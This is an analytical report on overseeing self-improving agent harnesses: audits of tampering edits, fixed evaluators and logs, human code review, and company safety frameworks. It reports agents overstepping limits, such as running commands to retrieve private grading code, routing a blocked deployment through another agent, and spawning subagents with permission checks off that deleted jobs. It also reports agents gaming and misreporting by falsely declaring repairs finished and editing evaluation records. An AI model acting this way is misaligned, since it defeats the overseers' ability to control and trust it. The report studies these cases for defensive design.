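Real changes had no reliable labels, so the researchers first built a test for auditors. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded changes from three self-improving systems. The edits in each pair were in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one broke a requirement. When asked about a particular edit, Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate model, at 90.4%. The researchers chose the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the audit. When it had to find the bad edits without being pointed to them, it found 74.9%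 of them and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Luna examined the published records of four self-improving systems and of ScientistOne, an automated research system that does not evolve its own harness.

| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
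| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These figures are one model's judgements, not rates of cheating, and people checked only a sample of its output. Suppose a change contains ten harmless edits and Luna has an independent 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. It would then report tampering in 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%, of such changes. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble bad ones. Even the ranking of the systems is uncertain, since larger changes give the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm.

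The audit may also have missed things, because Luna overlooked a quarter of the planted edits. A model from Luna's own family wrote those edits, so Luna may do worse on edits by other models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they evolved for coding. This is compatible with many of Luna's findings, because a careless change to a log can break a record without malice. It also fits the auditor's findings in that system, 30% of which concerned recording. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation.

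The most useful result for an assessor is that some findings appeared in the first ten rounds and persisted to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. The best agents at the end of the runs had an average of 3.5 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. False alarms inflate these numbers too, but later versions would inherit a real fault in the same way, and an audit of only the latest change would miss it.

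### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Agents have also reached off-limits grading code. OpenAI reported that on 19 July 2026, five of its agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). METR investigated the Hugging Face intrusion described earlier, which happened the same month, and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers.

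In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent was allowed to edit the code that wrote the markers. OpenAI's grading code was private, but the agents got to it anyway. A company therefore has to decide where its barriers belong and also test them.

Clinton describes a case at Anthropic that did not involve a break-in. The agent there responds to alerts about the company's running software. It reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes a fix. It has permission to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but it cannot deploy a fix.

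After a model upgrade, this agent, unprompted, messaged another Claude agent that could write code over Slack and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the request, as the company had intended. Clinton's lesson was to draw the boundary "around access and actions, not around a model's instructions" or around beliefs about what the model can do. Any assessment of an agent's access also has to include the other agents it can ask for help.

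Each permission seemed harmless on its own. Posting a message changes no software, and there were good reasons to let the second agent write code. A company can find such combinations by drawing an arrow from each agent to everything it can change and to every agent that might act on its messages. An agent can affect anything it reaches by following the arrows, unless something along the way stops it, as the human reviewer did in this case.

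If the invented company's coding agent can't edit the action log but can message a maintenance agent that can, the log is not protected. The company could tell the maintenance agent to refuse log changes requested by other agents, but this would rely on a model following one more instruction. It would be safer to remove the maintenance agent's permission to alter old log entries, which it probably never needs.

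Shah and Kathrotia compared instructions with enforcement in a small experiment. Their agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, sometimes declared a repair finished without changing or testing anything. After a model added a rule against this to the agent's instructions, the number of such cases on 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project rose from three to six. There were none in another version, where the harness prevented the agent from finishing until it had made a change, the files compiled and a test had passed.

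The numbers are small, and the second version of the harness also differed in other ways. The stronger Gemini 4 Argon had no unchecked endings on the same tasks, even without the rule. Better models may need fewer reminders, but a company can't assume that an upgrade will make an agent easier to contain. Anthropic's incident-response agent got around a limit after an upgrade.

### What recent systems keep fixed

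Shah and Kathrotia's design rule for self-modifying systems is that the harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents whose code can be improved, adds that someone other than the agent making the improvements must hold the specification and the evaluation criteria.

For a coding agent, the rule covers four things:

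- **The evaluator**, including the tests, the expected answers and the code that adds up the score. The agent should not be able to read hidden tests either, as the answer-key leak in the Hyperagents trials showed.
- **The records**, which should come from outside the agent's code and go to storage where the agent can't alter or delete earlier entries.
- **The execution boundary**, meaning the software that actually runs commands and limits access to files, networks and other agents. A new version of the harness should never be able to give itself more access than its parent had.
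- **The acceptance rule**, which decides whether a new version replaces the old one.

The operating system can enforce most of this. In the invented company, the agent could run under an account that can't write to the grading files. A separate service could run the agent's commands and send a record of each to another machine. The grader would start only after the agent stops, and the acceptance program would belong to an account that the agent can't use.

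Three recent systems keep the model's weights fixed but differ in how much else they let the agent change. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change only certain settings, while *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lets it rewrite almost everything. ELITE, built by Ren, Rong and colleagues, does not use task scores to choose its next version.

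| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed | When a new version is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | Declared settings in one file, such as instructions, memory and limits on tool use | The evaluator, the test environment and the acceptance rule | It passes more tasks in at least one of two sets and no fewer in the other |
| Xu's system | Any part of the harness except the interface that calls the model, runs commands and records the run | That interface, the graders and a few engineering checks | It changes only the harness, adds no more than a set number of lines and completes a trial run |
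| ELITE | The agent's source code, within a permitted area | Checks that the program is valid | It compiles, keeps the required interfaces and passes basic trial runs |

Self-Harness improved scores in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that its developers tried. The largest gain was from 44.4% to 85.0%. The agent can't see the second set of tasks, but the acceptance rule rejects any version that does worse on it. An improvement on both sets is therefore weaker evidence than an equal improvement on tasks not used for selection.

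Xu's agents have more freedom, but they can't edit the interface that records every run. As long as the grader read that record, an agent there could not have hidden its tool use by removing markers from its own code. Xu also adds reference answers and grading tests only after the agent has finished. A script and then other agents searched the evaluation records for cheating and confirmed no cases. But the acceptance rule doesn't depend on scores, so a harness can get worse and still be accepted. The harness that GPT-5.6 Luna developed ended up scoring lower than its 49-line starting version.

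In ELITE, scores don't affect which version survives, so an agent gains nothing by changing how it is scored. ELITE proposes seven changes to the same parent, builds each separately, and has the model combine the compatible ones. Its final agents averaged 76.1% across three benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the researchers removed the fixed validity checks, the average fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The method therefore needed simple checks that a program still works, even with no score to game. Those checks don't test whether the program is safe, so a permission check that reads only the first word of a command would pass them all.

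### What fixed parts cost

The obvious drawback is that the agent can't improve what it can't change, including an acceptance rule that makes mistakes. Suppose that Self-Harness's rule compares two versions on two sets of 50 tasks, that the old version passes half of them on average, and that each result is independent. Nearly half the time, the rule will reject an edit that raises the true pass rate to 55%, because the new version will score lower on at least one set or the same on both. It will accept an edit that makes no difference more than a quarter of the time. Repeated runs reduce both errors, but they cost money, and the agent can't propose a better rule.

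*Veritas* (2026) used a similarly strict procedure to improve a harness that writes checks for other agents' work. A mechanical check first rejected edits that might suit only particular tasks. The researchers then kept an edit only if it brought the harness's results closer to the official verdicts on a separate set of tasks. Four of 32 edits passed, but this count doesn't show how many of the other 28 were useful and failed by chance.

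Strict rules need not reduce performance much. Shah and Kathrotia had a model rewrite a whole harness without restrictions, and the result solved 17 of 40 new tasks. A harness changed one part at a time, under a fixed acceptance rule, solved 16 and used about a tenth as much text per task. The rule had rejected a proposal to let the agent take more steps, a change that raised its score on the practice tasks but lowered it on the validation tasks. With Gemini 4 Argon, the restricted version solved 15 tasks and the unrestricted one solved 12.

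A model may have written the fixed part itself. In the invented company's component table, the agent had written both the evaluator and the action log, and one engineer had reviewed each. Locking them stops the agent from making them worse, but it also preserves any faults missed in review. The next version of the agent will then be tested and logged by code that an earlier version wrote.

In *VeriEvolve* (2026), models write an evaluator, a program that judges whether a task has been done correctly, and the system freezes it before searching for better ways to do the task. On 122 results held out while the models were building the evaluators, their verdicts matched those of an independently written evaluator 113 times. The other nine verdicts (7%) were wrong. This error rate would be good enough for many purposes if the errors were random. Selection makes the errors more serious, because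 if some of them let bad work pass, the search will favour agents that produce that kind of work.

VeriEvolve freezes its evaluator during each search but has models revise it between searches, because the results can reveal requirements that the evaluator left out. *Verify by Doing* (2026) allows more change. Its permissions and acceptance rules stay fixed, but the evaluating model's checklists and procedures evolve alongside the agent. This could correct a bad checklist sooner, but it makes a rising score harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the checklist may have become easier.

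For the tools that oversight depends on, it seems better to freeze the evaluator during each run and revise it between runs. The agent can still suggest improvements, as long as it can't implement them. Whenever the company adopts a new evaluator, it should also use it to rescore the old version of the agent. Suppose version 12 scored 61% with the old evaluator and version 13 scores 68% with the new one. If version 12 also scores 68% with the new evaluator, the seven-point gain came from the change in scoring.

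## Deciding what people must still read and approve

Rescoring an old version of the agent shows whether a new evaluator is more lenient, but a person still has to decide whether to adopt the evaluator. People can make only a small share of such decisions, because agents now write far more than anyone can read. In Anthropic's main codebase, the number of changes merged each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At ten minutes per change, 625 people would each need a full eight-hour day to read 30,000 changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

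### One change from draft to release

The codebase figures come from *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), which Wang wrote with two colleagues. Claude Code has a separate codebase, where a typical change goes through these stages:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, which flags untidy or suspicious code. A second agent reads the change in a fresh session.
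2. Once the pull request is open, automated tests run on several platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the surviving ones appear in order of severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier judges how risky the change is and asks for approval from no person, one or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
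6. The tests run again with the change applied to the latest version of the code.
7. The change reaches Anthropic's own staff first, behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off), and then goes gradually to users.
8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch off the flag, fix the problem or revert the change.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. Wang argues that whether a person read the code is only a rough stand-in for the better question of what could go wrong with the change and which check would catch it.

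In the permission-check story, the engineer who asked the agent for a looser check would count as the author. If the classifier rated the change as low risk, that engineer's quick skim could be the only human review it received.

Anthropic would probably treat such a change more strictly. Fung (2026) says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that the team wants domain experts to review trust boundaries and security-sensitive code. Willison, a programmer who reported on an interview about Claude Code in July, says people still review critical changes, while the team relies more on automated review for the product's "outer layers". According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the automated tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

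Agents also respond to review comments. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), an agent may fix a problem that a reviewer found before the author has returned to the pull request. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink. If an agent revises a change after a person has approved it, nobody has approved the version that merges. An approval should therefore cover one exact version of the code, and GitHub has a setting that cancels approvals when the code changes.

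Other companies can now buy much of this process. In November Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review customers' pull requests, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

### What the revert figures leave out

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures are the best published evidence that the process works, and they would be hard to explain if code quality had collapsed.

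To illustrate with made-up totals, if the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, it had 50 reverts. If merges then exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, to 3%, reverts would rise by a fifth, to 60 out of 2,000 merges. When merges double, the number of reverts falls only if the revert rate drops by more than half. The rate is the right figure for deciding how far to trust one change, but the total number of reverts matters more for users.

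The share could also fall without any improvement in review. The team might make the same 1,000 changes with the same 50 reverts, while agents add 1,000 small corrections to help text, of which the team reverts 10. The total would also be 60 reverts in 2,000 merges. And some bad changes are never reverted, because the team can switch off a flag or release a further fix instead.

The bigger problem with the tools that oversight depends on is that a team can revert only the faults somebody notices. The action log that cuts off long commands might count as a success for years. A broken monitor could even improve the figures, because fewer alarms would mean fewer investigations and so fewer reverts. If a company reduces human review until reverts or incidents start to rise, it may get no warning about these tools. It needs to plant faults in them to see whether its checks still work.

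Clinton found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had got past every check in use at the time, including any human reviewers, so the finding supports adding Claude to the existing reviewers. To justify removing a person, Anthropic would need to know how many bugs Claude approves that a person would have stopped. It can't learn that from past incidents, because they include only bugs that people didn't stop.

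The estimate may also be too high. The Claude Code team tests its reviewer on past incidents and, paddo reports, keeps a change only if the score rises. If engineers had tuned the claude.ai reviewer on the same incidents the analysis used, it would do better on them than on new bugs. The analysis also omits faults that nobody noticed.

Clinton also reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments grew from 16% to 54% after Anthropic required the reviewing agents to prove that each finding was valid. The proofs make the comments more credible, but this share doesn't show how many faults still get through review. Downtime is a measure closer to actual harm, although it misses silent faults. At the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled.

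### What a sample of approvals can catch

Anthropic sorts its code by risk, and some entire codebases still require strict human approval. For the rest, Clinton says, the company logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. Tests of firm rules, such as the rule that one user can never read another's data, can trigger further human review.

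Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose agents merge 30,000 changes a day, one in 1,000 is bad, and people read a random 5%. Reading those 1,500 changes at ten minutes each is a day's work for about 31 people. On average, the sample includes 1.5 of the 30 bad changes. If the readers notice half of the bad changes they read, they find fewer than one a day on average.

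Sampling works better against repeated mistakes. If an agent makes the same mistake in 45 changes, a 5% sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). People can also use the sample to estimate the overall rate of bad changes. In 20 working days, they would read 30,000 changes. If they recognized every bad change they read and found 30, the true rate would probably be between 0.7 and 1.4 per thousand. They would detect a doubling of the rate within a month, but not within a day.

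Weighting the sample by risk lets people read many more of the bad changes. Suppose 1,000 of the day's changes affect important tools and contain 10 of the 30 bad ones. With the same 1,500 readings, people could read all 1,000 of these and a random 500 of the rest. They would then read about 10.3 bad changes on average, nearly seven times as many as with an unweighted sample.

That gain depends on sorting the changes correctly. If the classifier wrongly rates a bad change as low risk, there is only a 1.7% chance that a person will read it. The company should therefore test the classifier on changes whose risk people have already judged, and treat it as one of the tools that oversight depends on. Because people sample approvals after the fact, a bad change may already be running when they find it.

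### How well people review

Human review was never a very strong check. Clinton points out that it has long been the accepted standard, yet software still ships with security bugs. Anthropic's announcement of its review product, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, describes an existing bug in code that a change happened to touch. A person skimming the change probably wouldn't have looked for it.

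Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file, and they approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company blamed approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that a classifier would make these decisions by default on several plans, partly because it had caught more dangerous commands than people did.

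华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the details. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers carry out coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. The classifier judged the same commands. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
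|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89.0%. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers also did worst where a second check was most needed, stopping only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Tiredness or habit seems to have mattered too, since testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

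These testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Answering a prompt mid-task is also very different from sitting down to read a permission check. The result is good evidence against counting a quick click as oversight, but it is little evidence of how well an engineer would review with half an hour and a specific question.

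The same article reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users may have preferred another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of caught mistakes, but the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a long run of small requests. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends shifting human attention towards whether a change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. This would not have helped with the permission check, because the plan to stop blocking harmless commands was reasonable and the fault was in how the code carried it out.

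*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with faults deliberately added. Some participants saw certain passages labelled as AI-generated, while others saw the same passages without the label. The label made people spend more time on the code but did not change how they examined it. Telling reviewers to be wary of AI-written code may therefore slow them down without making them more careful, although files this short don't present the main difficulty of reviewing a large change.

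In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from agents. The human suggestions may have been better, but a program is also easier to ignore than a colleague. Agents' suggestions, when adopted, increased the code's size and complexity more than human suggestions did.

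Some programmers have concluded that they should stop reading code. Bronsdon (2026) argues in *My Robot Army* that agents should produce the evidence that a change works, another model should check it, and people should handle exceptions and questions of judgement. Even Bronsdon exempts code that must not go wrong from this approach. Permission checks and action logs belong in that category, though they may be only a few lines long and look routine.

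### Whether anyone has to understand the code

Reviewing code also teaches people how it works. Osmani wrote in June that teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. Review by agents doesn't replace this learning. In the comparison of human and agent reviewers, more than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or improvements, while people also wrote about understanding, testing and passing on knowledge.

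The Claude Code team accepts part of this loss. Nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and the team doesn't think anybody needs one (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). Fung says that engineers with a question about some code used to look for the person who wrote it, but now they ask Claude first.

*Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary, objects that people who have gotten by with partial understanding may still need more. If Claude both writes the code and explains it, the team also needs a way to tell when a confident explanation is wrong. The commentary has no evidence that this has caused harm at Anthropic, but the objection is fair.

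Few people have ever understood all of a large program, so the team's claim is reasonable for Claude Code as a whole. It is much less reasonable for the parts that restrain the agent or record what it does. If nobody knows which commands the permission check allows, people have to ask the same model the check is supposed to limit.

A randomised trial suggests that asking the model can sway an expert's decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by having 50 professional analysts study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts didn't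 know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that analysts would accept a bad argument as readily. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An engineer who fluently explains a change may therefore be repeating what the agent said about it.

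A better test is to ask the engineer to predict what the code will do. Before approving the new permission check, the engineer could mark which of 20 command lines it will let through, then run the check on them. An engineer who has read only the agent's summary, that the check no longer blocks harmless commands, would expect it to stop a line that lists some files and then deletes them. When the check let that line through, the engineer would discover both their own misunderstanding and the fault.

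Other organisations have difficulties similar to Anthropic's. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026).

82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. A team can therefore follow a rule that a person must review every change while most of its reviewers miss details such as the first-word rule. Reviewers also need help choosing where to look, since 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes deserve closer scrutiny.

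CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so benefits from a finding that human reviewers are overwhelmed. Respondents also judged their own understanding, which nobody tested. Still, only 22% said their organisations track defects that escape into finished software. Most of the other organisations would have trouble telling whether their reviews work, whether people or AI do them.

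### Which approvals to keep for people

The invented company can use the component table to decide most of what people must read. They should read changes to tools whose faults would hide other faults or end up in the model's weights. They can leave changes to the progress display to automated review and check an occasional sample.

| What changes | Who approves it | What they do before approving |
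|---|---|---|
| Action log, permission check or isolation | Two people, neither of whom asked for the change | Read every line and predict the results of some test cases |
| Reward code or evaluator | Two people, one from outside the team that wants the higher score | Check what data the code receives and rescore an old version |
| Monitor | One person from the security team | Run it on planted examples, including ones that the last version caught |
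| Approval rules or risk classifier | Two people | Compare the old and new decisions on last month's changes |
| Progress display | Nobody | Nothing, though people read a small random sample afterwards |

For changes in the first four rows, the company should not let the requester be the only approver. The requester wants the complaints to stop, has usually just read the agent's explanation and may have seen the tests pass. The survey suggests that organisations would otherwise struggle to say who is accountable for the result. When an agent writes the code, another agent reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the requester accountable and 14% the approver.

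A fixed rule is safer than a classifier for deciding which changes go to these people. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a GitHub product that works this way. A policy file states how many people must approve a change to each part of the code and where Claude may approve instead. When several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. The product reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request that loosens the policy must still satisfy the old one.

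Rules based on location can also miss changes to shared code that a protected component uses. For example, the permission check might call a function in a general utilities folder to split a line into separate commands. An agent could change that function for another product and break the permission check without triggering the rule. The protected list should include every file that a protected component uses. An ordinary program can identify most of these files.

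The list also has to stay short enough that people can properly read the changes it covers. If 20 changes a week each need two approvers, and each approver spends half an hour on a change, reviewing takes 20 hours a week, or four hours each for five engineers. At 200 changes a week, it would take all five of them full time, and they would soon start to skim. If the number grows that much, the company can move code that changes often out of the protected components, or stop agents from making optional changes to them.

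To find out whether the approvers are checking changes carefully, the company can add a change it knows is faulty to their queue about once a week, with a block that stops it from merging. Ten such changes would be too few to measure the approvers' catch rate precisely, but if they approved seven of the ten, their approval would clearly be a poor safeguard. The company could then give them more time and fewer changes to review, or write a mechanical test for the kinds of fault they missed.

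## Deciding when a changed harness needs a new safety assessment

Even careful approvers usually review one change at a time. A safety assessment covers the whole system, but companies mostly run one when they have a new model, and the harness can change every day between assessments. The agent in the permission-check story became able to delete files without any change to its weights, so nothing would have prompted a new assessment.

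rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report, describes an incident at Anthropic involving an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and monitoring didn't cover them. The company found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

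In the other lapse, a setting left the filters against biological-weapons requests off for outside contractors for eleven months, across about 133 million exchanges. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. Anthropic still downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February assessment had come out while the filters were off, and a new model did not prompt the downgrade.

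### An argument for auditing the harness

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that checking whether a model's weights have changed is not enough. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.) They consider an agent that revises its own work in rounds. Let V₀ be the quality of the first draft on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ηₜ be the gain in round t. If every round brings some gain, the gains together can't exceed the room left at the start:

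η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

The gains therefore have to shrink towards zero. The same is true if the agent's tools limit it to a maximum B below 1.

Suppose a draft starts with a score of 0.4, and the agent can't get it above 0.6 with its present tools. Each round might gain half as much as the last, starting at 0.1. After five rounds the draft would score about 0.594 and barely be improving, so an assessor might conclude that the agent had reached its limit. The agent then writes a script that runs each test in isolation, which lets it check new kinds of fix, and keeps the script for later rounds. If the script raises the maximum to 0.8, the next gain could be about 0.1 again, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

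The paper's criterion is that improvement levels off unless the set of changes the agent can reach keeps growing. Growth alone doesn't prevent levelling off, because the gains can still shrink as the set grows. Steady gains also can't last forever on a scale that stops at 1, so endless improvement only makes sense for a goal with no maximum.

The algebra is simple, and the researchers checked it in Lean. The claim about harnesses depends on two assumptions that they state but do not prove. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes while the weights stay fixed. The second is that each set of weights has a final ceiling that no harness the model could build would let it exceed. If both are true, an agent with frozen weights will eventually level off but may improve in bursts first. The paper gives no way to measure the final ceiling.

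Its evidence is consistent with this picture but doesn't confirm it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each had four rounds to fix 55 real software problems. The average gain from one round to the next fell from 0.097 to 0.033 for Haiku and from 0.156 to 0.029 for Sonnet. But problems the model had already solved counted as zero gain, and the remaining ones were harder, so the gains might have shrunk even without a ceiling. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one commit (saved change) to the next. It tended to fall in 9,395 sessions by programmers working before AI tools too, so the decline may be a normal part of editing.

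Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better test but have not run it. They would run one model in four harnesses: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that lets the agent write tools and keep them. For each harness, they would count the tasks that the agent solves in at least one of many attempts. If the count were the same for all four, the hypothesis would be wrong.

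### How much a harness change can matter

In the best cases from the Mendel Gödel Machine and Self-Harness, changes to the harness alone raised a model's score by more than 40 percentage points. Those gains are about as large as the gap between Haiku and Sonnet in the experiment just described, where Haiku fully solved 29–38% of the problems and Sonnet 71–75%. However, the benchmarks differ, and the two harness results are among the largest reported, so a typical change will do much less.

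Higher scores don't prove that the agent can solve anything new. It may only be solving on the first attempt what it used to solve on the fifth. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that an unmodified agent did as well on command-line tasks when it had more attempts, which suggests that solving the same tasks in fewer attempts explains part of the gain. Even that kind of improvement can matter for safety, since an agent that succeeds sooner gives a monitor less time to notice it.

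The paper's criterion also leaves out changes that make an agent more dangerous without making it better at its work. The loosened permission check, for example, removed a restriction without adding to the model's abilities. An assessor has to track both new abilities and removed restrictions.

### What the companies' frameworks count

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out when they will assess a model for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting one, and notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on these frameworks. A gap in the frameworks can therefore end up in the law.

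Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that these frameworks test models with good harnesses but tie reassessment mainly to training. They cite an Anthropic rule that called for reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. That rule dates from 2024 and now appears only in the policy's changelog.

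The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The regular reports must cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

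These rules still focus on the model, so they don't clearly require an early analysis when a better harness makes an already assessed model more capable. A separate commitment covers weakened safeguards. Anthropic undertakes to keep its practices in line with what the last report described, or to report noteworthy departures. But it will generally disclose those departures in the next report, so a loosened permission check could be in use for months before anyone outside the company heard of it.

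OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harness changes more directly. It applies to any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because harnesses keep improving. Its weakness is that coverage depends on what counts as "substantial" or "significant". An internal committee decides unclear cases, but a harness may go through a hundred small changes without any one of them looking significant enough to send to the committee.

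OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to think that the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. One of its examples is a model whose integration into OpenAI's own systems materially increases risk, which could describe a change to internal tooling. OpenAI also checks every six months whether an update is needed, but won't consider one necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and a monitor that stopped working would not change them. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

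According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework calls for testing with a suitable harness and enough computing power, and ties reassessment to the end of a post-training run. The test would then reflect the best harness available that day, not one that an agent wrote a month later.

### Thresholds for automated research

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds for AI that automates AI research:

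| Threshold | What it takes to reach it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Outside review of any risk report with major redactions |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
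| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's fivefold standard is higher still. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that about three years' worth of progress could pass before OpenAI's standard takes effect. That figure is right if "several months" means seven. The post also objects that nobody outside OpenAI checks the result and that the framework doesn't define "generation".

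For models rated High in self-improvement, OpenAI's framework lists only stronger security to protect the model from theft. It requires safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use under its High cybersecurity category. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, but Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented those safeguards.

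### What the risk reports conclude

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found this conclusion inadequately supported and noted that it rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees mentioned earlier.

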